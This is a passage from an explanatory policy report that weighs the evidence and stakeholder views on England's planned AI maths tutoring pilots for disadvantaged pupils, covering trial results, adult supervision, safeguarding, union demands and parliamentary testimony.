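In the Tennessee and Maryland trials, which Barshay compares, the younger students were the ones who benefited, though they also had an adult in the room. It would therefore be too simple to say that AI tutors suit older students and fail younger ones.

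The students in Ennion's study were closer in age, at 16 to 18, but they had chosen to stay in education and were attempting problems above A-level standard. Her results suggest that a teacher is better at getting students through very hard questions, and that an AI tutor may be less stressful than searching the web alone. The comparison with searching alone is more realistic for a disadvantaged pupil who has no tutor. Likewise, in StudentBench, the gain over no tutoring matters more for these pupils than the near tie with human tutors. However, Northcutt and colleagues had no group that practised alone for an hour, so some of that gain may have come from practice rather than the tutor.

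Together, the studies make it likely that an AI tutor can teach GCSE maths to a pupil who is willing to work at it, but they don't show how much it would teach a pupil who isn't. The Cambridge finding also gives the government a reason to check the quality of each tool's feedback separately from its accuracy, because an accurate tool could still leave the pupil with 2/7 wondering what she did wrong.

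### Does a child using an AI tutor need an adult?

How well an AI teaches is a different question from whether a child using it needs an adult. StudentBench is therefore not an argument for letting children use AI tutors alone, nor is the Cambridge finding an argument for the association's proposal to keep an educator in the loop.

Even if AI tutors teach exactly as well as human tutors on average, a pupil may tell the software that someone is hurting her, or never open it. The averages could also be the same if an AI tutor helps nine pupils slightly more than a human would and leaves the tenth completely lost, but an adult in the room might notice the tenth. StudentBench's students had no adult beside them, but they were adults themselves and were paid to keep working.

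Even if AI tutors teach less well than people, they could be worth using unsupervised if they are safe and the alternative is no help. Revision guides also teach less well than tutors, and teachers aren't expected to watch pupils read them. The Cambridge finding is an argument for paying for human tutors, but not for paying adults to supervise software, because occasional checks by a teaching assistant don't give pupils a human tutor.

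If an AI tutor's weakness is its feedback, an adult who reads and approves its messages can improve the teaching as well as keep the child safe. As the feedback improves, the teaching reason for approval becomes weaker, but the safeguarding reason stays the same.

Researchers need to compare AI with a human tutor to find out how well it teaches. That comparison doesn't show whether a child needs an adult, which requires testing the same AI with and without one. In Eedi's 2026 trial, people check every AI message, so the results can show only how well AI teaches with that checking in place.

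The Stanford reading trials made the second comparison. The 74's *Even With Human Help, Kids Need Motivation to Use AI Tutors* reports that 355 American children in grades 1 to 5 (roughly ages 6 to 11) used the AI tutor either alone or with support from a human tutor, who also fixed technical problems and tried to build a relationship with them. The disappointing results are evidence against the idea that any adult involvement will help, but the human tutors' main job was to get young children to use the software, not to correct its output.

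The government could run its own equivalence test to answer the second question. It would randomly assign pupils to use the same tool with or without an adult, and decide beforehand how much less learning it would accept without the adult. With StudentBench's margin of 0.25 standard deviations, about 550 pupils might be enough, but that margin would allow a loss several times the gain in the Tennessee trial. A margin of 0.1 would be more sensible and would require about 3,400 pupils, or more if schools assigned whole classes instead of individual pupils. The eight suppliers could probably reach that number only by combining their pilots.

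A trial like this would measure learning but provide little evidence about safeguarding, because few of the 3,400 pupils would disclose abuse to a maths tutor during a pilot. The government could test safeguarding more directly by having adults pose as pupils, send staged disclosures in the evening and time how long a person takes to respond.

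## What teachers, unions, charities and researchers have said

Most of the organisations that have commented on the government's plan agree with the tutors that software should not replace people. But the education unions mainly want power over which tools schools adopt, and the school leaders' union ASCL wants the government to pay for human tutors again. Carl Morris asked for an educator to take part whenever a child uses an AI tutor, but few of the organisations have made the same request.

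Their statements are good evidence of what people fear and would agree to, and sometimes of what happens in classrooms, but poor evidence of how much pupils learn. For example, school staff believed the National Tutoring Programme was raising attainment, but its evaluators found only small or uncertain gains.

### Power to reject a tool

Nine unions published a joint statement, *An urgent call for educator voice in AI and EdTech*, on 14 January 2026, twelve days before the government announced its plan for AI tutors. They included the National Education Union, the school leaders' union NAHT and UNISON, which represents support staff. The original is on the website of EIS, a Scottish teachers' union. A tenth union, UCAC from Wales, has since signed the TUC's version. ASCL is not a signatory.

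The unions want educators and their unions to be "central to every stage of AI adoption". They were writing about AI in education generally and did not mention AI tutors.

| Stage | What the unions want | The AI tutoring programme so far |
|---|---|---|
| National policy | Early and continuing consultation, and "decision-making power" | Ministers announced the plan, and the DfE then asked possible suppliers for their views |
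| Design | Educators and unions involved from early on | Teachers help suppliers design and test the tools |
| Choosing tools locally | Time and authority for staff to select tools or reject them | Undecided, since schools might buy the tools or get them through a national contract |
| Use and evaluation | Staff lead the introduction of tools and can pause or end their use | Teachers get reports on learning, and suppliers report on the effects of the pilots |

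The unions demanded much more than the tutors, who asked to be heard before a wide rollout. But the unions did not ask for an adult to be present when a child uses a tool. If a school's staff approved an AI tutor after a careful review, and pupils then used it alone at home, the unions would have most of what they wanted, but Morris would not have the educator in the loop that he wants.

The power to pause an AI tool could help when it teaches badly, a problem the DfE's safety standards hardly cover. If a maths department noticed twenty pupils making the same new mistake with ratio, it could stop using the software that week without waiting for the supplier to agree that anything was wrong. But somebody would have to notice the pattern, and pausing the tool would also take it away from pupils it was helping.

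The unions want some of these decisions to go through collective bargaining, which would strengthen the unions as well as protect pupils. Self-employed tutors outside these unions would gain little from collective bargaining.

### What parents and pupils have been asked

The unions' statement is part of a project run by the TUC, the national federation of trade unions, and the organisation Connected by Data. They commissioned the polling company Survation to question 1,251 UK parents online in December 2025. According to AEP's *Parents back unions’ urgent call to make education staff central* (2026), 80% of parents trusted educators to make decisions about AI in education, compared with 56% who trusted government and regulators. Only 38% said anyone had consulted them about AI use in their child's education. Of those who had never been consulted, 58% wanted to be.

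The TUC's *Parents and unions agree* argues that parents do not want AI to enter classrooms "quietly through procurement contracts, pilots, or national strategies". The poll only partly supports this. Half of parents said they would be more supportive of a tool that educators had endorsed, but a parent can trust teachers to choose software without objecting to a government pilot. Parents were also more hopeful about AI than the unions' campaign might suggest, with 47% expecting it to enhance teaching and support and 23% expecting it to diminish them.

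Better-off parents were more likely to think that AI would improve education, which is awkward for the government because its AI tutors are meant for children from poorer families. The TUC suggests that wealthier parents may see AI as an extra resource for a school that already has plenty, while poorer parents may expect it to add to their school's problems. This is a guess, but it fits the tutors' unease about starting with disadvantaged pupils.

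Other surveys show that AI use is already common among young people. Greensheets' *Benefits of AI will be ‘squandered’ without urgent action, report warns* (2026) reports that 87% of 4,000 young people polled in England by the think tank Public First had used an AI tool. Use was highest, at 90%, among 13- and 14-year-olds, who are about the age of the youngest pupils in the government's plan. Public First's *Parent Voice Project launches latest report* (2026) reports that the share of parents who believe their children use AI for homework rose from 47% to 57% in ten months. Davies' *Generative AI in Education* describes discussions among more than 1,000 pupils in 23 schools and other settings in England about how schools, the government and AI companies should approach the technology. Those discussions ended six weeks before the government announced the tutoring plan.

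None of these surveys seems to have asked about AI tutors. A pupil who uses ChatGPT for a history essay has not agreed to an AI maths tutor that records everything she types, and she may prefer a human tutor. The National Education Union did ask teachers about the plan, and about half opposed it, but teachers can't consent on behalf of families.

The partner schools would be a good place to ask pupils, after a term with the tool, whether they would choose to keep it, swap it for a weekly small-group session with a human tutor, or have neither. Their answers would not show which option teaches more maths, but they might help explain why some pupils never log in.

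### Is an AI tutor better than no tutor?

When the government announced the plan, the DfE told Chantler-Hicks that the tools would be "levelling the playing field for those who cannot afford private tutors". This is the strongest argument for AI tutors, because most of the worst-off pupils have never had a private tutor, so the fair comparison for them is between an AI tutor and no help.

Suppliers make the same argument and add that critics often attack the wrong product. Third Space Learning's *One-To-One Tutoring Works* contrasts a pupil asking ChatGPT for homework help with a structured system in which the AI delivers lessons it cannot alter. The distinction is real, and the trial results suggest that design matters, but the company sells the structured kind and so benefits from drawing it. Lucas (2026), in *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'*, reported for Schools Week that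 a DfE-backed pilot found many education technology firms make claims about their products that are mostly "impossible to substantiate". The figures on who has a tutor come from the Sutton Trust, so the argument about access does not depend on trusting the suppliers.

Pepe Di'Iasio, ASCL's general secretary, told Starkey he was disappointed that ministers seemed unwilling to revive a national tutoring programme even though they acknowledge the benefits of one-to-one support. He said that closing the gap between disadvantaged pupils and their classmates "cannot be done on the cheap" and that AI must not be seen as the sole solution.

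However, dropping the AI programme would not pay for what ASCL wants. At the 2020/21 price of roughly £700 per pupil, the £2.4 million for the eight AI contracts would buy one-to-one tuition for about 3,400 pupils, less than 1% of the 450,000. ASCL's real disagreement is with the decision not to spend hundreds of millions of pounds on tutoring. Ministers might find that decision easier to defend because the AI plan lets them say that help is coming, but they ended the old subsidy well before announcing the plan.

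Charities that provide human tutors have mostly welcomed the plan, with conditions. Tutor Trust calls it a promising first step in *DfE announce new AI tuition tools*, and says that using ChatGPT has improved its own lesson plans. But it insists that AI can be truly effective only alongside face-to-face support, because good tutors are also role models. The charity has an obvious interest in this being true. It also has better evidence for its own work than most, since a randomised trial by the EEF found that its pupils made three months of extra progress.

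That trial shows that the charity's tutoring works, but not that AI could never do the same. To support its point about role models, the Tutor Trust quotes two pupils. Only one mentions the tutor, who "makes the lesson fun". The other likes having one-to-one time outside class for help with specific topics, which is roughly what the DfE hopes the software will provide.

Susannah Hardyman, who runs the charity Impetus and used to run Action Tutoring, took a similar position. She told Chantler-Hicks that AI could extend some key aspects of tutoring to many more pupils when used alongside tutors and teachers "who can keep a pupil engaged, encourage resilience, and establish trust". Her view is closer to what Morris asked for, although a teacher could do all of this without attending every session.

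Others think even supervised use is a mistake for some children. Nic Crossley, chief executive of Liberty Academy Trust, which runs three schools for autistic children, told Starkey that AI tutoring would still be "particularly risky" with a teaching assistant watching, because pupils could lose time with good teachers. Molly Kingsley of the campaign group SafeScreens made the broader accusation that the government was set to "experiment on disadvantaged children". But all trials are experiments, and releasing the tools without one would be worse.

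### What families buy when they pay for a tutor

The philosophers Tollon and Wieczorek make the most developed case against the rollout in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence and edtech in Education*, their written evidence to the House of Commons Education Committee. They argue that the government has misunderstood what rich families pay tutors for, which is "the sustained attention of an educated adult" who adapts to one particular child, challenges the child and gives encouragement. In their view, software can copy some of the instruction but not the relationship, so the government would be giving poorer children an imitation of a privilege without addressing the causes of their disadvantage.

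Suppose a boy panicked in a test last week, and his tutor starts today's session with a question she knows he can answer. An AI tutor with a record of the test could choose the same question. Tollon and Wieczorek would presumably reply that with the AI, nobody has noticed him, and that children build self-confidence partly when a person who matters to them recognises what they achieve. They may be right, but this claim about how children develop needs its own evidence. Evaluations of AI in schools could provide it if they measured pupils' social development and relationships with teachers as well as their learning, as Tollon and Wieczorek recommend.

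Their argument alone doesn't answer the point about access. Pupils without tutors already lack an adult's sustained attention at homework time, and giving them software does not take it away. They would be worse off only if the AI replaced a person or used up time they would have spent with one. Tollon and Wieczorek fear that this will happen, and urge the government to consider spending the money on recruiting and keeping teachers. The DfE says the tools will complement teaching. That will depend on what schools stop paying for once they have the tools, which a six-month pilot is unlikely to show.

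Two of their other claims are weaker. They wrote in May 2026 that there was no evidence of AI benefiting learning, but the Tutor CoPilot and LearnLM trials, which both involved human tutors, had already reported gains. They also question whether one-to-one tuition deserves its reputation, because children learn from working alongside each other. That objection would also apply to human tutors, so The Tutors' Association could not adopt the whole argument.

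### What witnesses told MPs

The Education Committee launched its inquiry in February, after the government announced the tutoring plan. The inquiry's page, *The use of Artificial Intelligence and EdTech in Education* (2026), lists 23 witnesses at three hearings in July, September and October. They include academics, a teachers' union and an executive from Pearson's exams business, but nobody from a tutoring organisation. MPs have spent some of their time on whether software can do a tutor's job, but they have not heard from a tutor in person. Tutors could send written evidence until 10 April.

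At the Education Committee's July session, its chair, Helen Hayes, asked whether an AI tutor could build confidence and rapport, or be a trusted adult for a child in care. Rose Luckin, an emeritus professor at University College London who advises schools on AI, said AI could help with this, but not necessarily by talking to the child. She described a small case study in Manchester in which a teaching assistant uses an AI tutor to support a pupil better. She said there was no evidence that having a child interact with an AI all the time would turn out well.

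David Monis-Weston, a former maths and physics teacher who works on education technology at the non-profit Purposeful Ventures, came closest to the tutors' position. He said many promising early studies had counted only the children who used the tool properly, and that these children tended to have resilience and support. More vulnerable children, he said, need someone they "do not want to let down". The worst case for him was a disadvantaged school that cannot recruit a specialist teacher and gets an AI tutor instead. Even so, he thought the government's approach was pretty good, as long as it kept humans involved.

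Neil Selwyn of Monash University in Australia told the Education Committee that teachers do a huge amount of hidden work to keep AI tutors running, like the staff who hover around supermarket self-checkouts. A rule requiring an educator in every session could therefore be met by someone who spent the whole session on technical tasks such as resetting passwords. Google's trial in Sierra Leone had separate staff to charge tablets and fix faults, which left the teachers free to teach. If the human tutors want an educator involved, they need to say what the educator should do.

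John Roberts, interim chief executive of Oak National Academy, a public body that provides free lesson materials, gave the government's view. He said he was a senior responsible owner of the AI tutoring programme, an official accountable for delivering it, and that the prime minister's office was sponsoring the programme. He told MPs that studies had sometimes found gains for high attainers and sometimes for low attainers, and that design and implementation mattered more than the underlying model.

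Roberts also gave a good example of how hard safeguarding can be. *Romeo and Juliet*, which most pupils study, ends with two young people killing themselves. If a pupil types that she understands why Juliet did it, the software has to distinguish between homework and a sign that she needs help. An English teacher who had set the essay would find this easier to judge, though not always easy. A tool that treats every such message as an emergency would overwhelm the school's safeguarding lead with alerts while a year group studies the play.

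The September hearing was about schools more generally. According to Tes' *Schools ‘desperate’ for clearer AI guidance* (2026), MPs heard that school leaders were struggling to respond to the rapid growth of AI. Two weeks later, the committee's chair said in Tes' *Helen Hayes* (2026) that schools "urgently need" an AI framework. The DfE has published detailed safety standards, but mainly for suppliers. Headteachers still have to decide which pupils may use a tool, when they may use it, and who will read the alerts.

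The committee does not appear to have published a report yet. When it does, the government will normally have to reply, which could give the tutors a clearer answer than they have had so far.

### Evidence first, or faster?

Becky Francis, the EEF's chief executive, warned from the start that the evidence on AI tutoring was thin. She told Chantler-Hicks that schools should monitor any use of AI tutors carefully and align it closely with classroom teaching. Her advice supports the tutors' call for testing, but it doesn't settle whether an adult should be present during sessions, since a school could monitor a tool by reading reports afterwards.

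Ten months later, her view had changed little. In the Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies*, published in November, she said there were still "significant gaps in our understanding" of how AI affects learning, because most research had looked at how it supports teachers. The EEF funds trials and unsurprisingly wants more, but the studies published in 2026 give her good reason to be unsure.

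Athene Donald, who chairs the DfE's Science Advisory Council, has given a similar warning. The council recently published eight principles for using evidence on fast-changing technology. In *AI and Inequalities in Schools*, Donald (2026) argues that researchers must always ask whether a tool helps long-term learning and whether it works differently for disadvantaged pupils. Otherwise, policy based on their findings could accidentally increase inequality. She also cites a Royal Society survey in which only 14% of teachers felt confident in all three kinds of AI knowledge it measured: how AI works, how to use it safely, and how to judge its effects on society. Without training, a teacher in the room may therefore be less of a safeguard than the tutors hope.

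Others think the government is moving too slowly. In September, the historian and former headteacher Anthony Seldon and the venture capitalist Tim Bunting published a report on AI in education through Public First. Lucas (2026) reports in *AI Taskforce needed in Department for Education, says report* that they want to temporarily move responsibility for AI from the DfE to a "rapid response unit" run by an outside expert. Greensheets adds that the unit would sit within the department and that they wanted it in place by 1 November. They also want Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, to downgrade schools that lack an effective AI strategy.

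The Tony Blair Institute's *Generation Ready* also proposes a dedicated AI unit with a clearly accountable senior leader. This has some appeal even for sceptics after the break-up of the technology department, because tutors and unions would at least know whom to talk to. The threat of a worse inspection grade is harder to reconcile with the unions' demands. A school whose staff had tried an AI tutor and rejected it for good reasons might worry that inspectors would judge its strategy weak.

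A government spokesperson responded that AI presents "significant opportunities and challenges" and that Lucy Powell, the new education secretary, was leading reform of the education system. In the response Greensheets published, the spokesperson did not say whether the government would set up the unit.

### Could the government still drop the plan?

Ben Williamson objects that the path from prototype to national standard leaves little room for public debate. According to Downes, he calls this path "experimental futuring", which roughly means that officials bring about the future they expect by building and testing pieces of it. Each step can look reasonable while nobody asks whether schools should have AI tutors at all.

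A trial can show that pupils with an AI tutor gained 0.1 standard deviations more than pupils without one, but not that their parents would rather have had a teaching assistant. Sandra Leaton Gray, a professor at University College London who appeared before MPs in October, makes a related criticism of English education policy in *AI is exposing the limits of education’s ‘what works’ obsession* (2026), arguing that better evidence about interventions is not the same as overcoming disadvantage.

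Selwyn went further and told the Education Committee that evidence from small studies of education technology never scales up to a whole school system. The National Tutoring Programme lends his claim some support, since its results fell well short of those in the trials behind it. Officials should therefore keep measuring results after a national launch, but they still need trials, because otherwise they would have to choose between products based on suppliers' claims.

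The government can reply that staged trials let it change its mind. Government Technology's *AI tutoring tools to be trialled in secondary schools* reports that evidence from the trials will inform the tools' wider use. Testing before debating also has some merit. In January, people were arguing about software that did not exist, and parents will find it easier to say whether they want an AI tutor once some of them have watched their children use one. Elected ministers made the decision, and a parliamentary committee is examining it.

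The reply is convincing about individual products but less so about the plan as a whole, because if five of the eight tools fail, the government will still have three tools and a launch date. A successful trial also would not show that families want the tools. Ministers could address much of Williamson's objection by stating publicly, before the pilots finish, which results would make them abandon the national launch, and by holding a public consultation, which the tutors stopped short of requesting.
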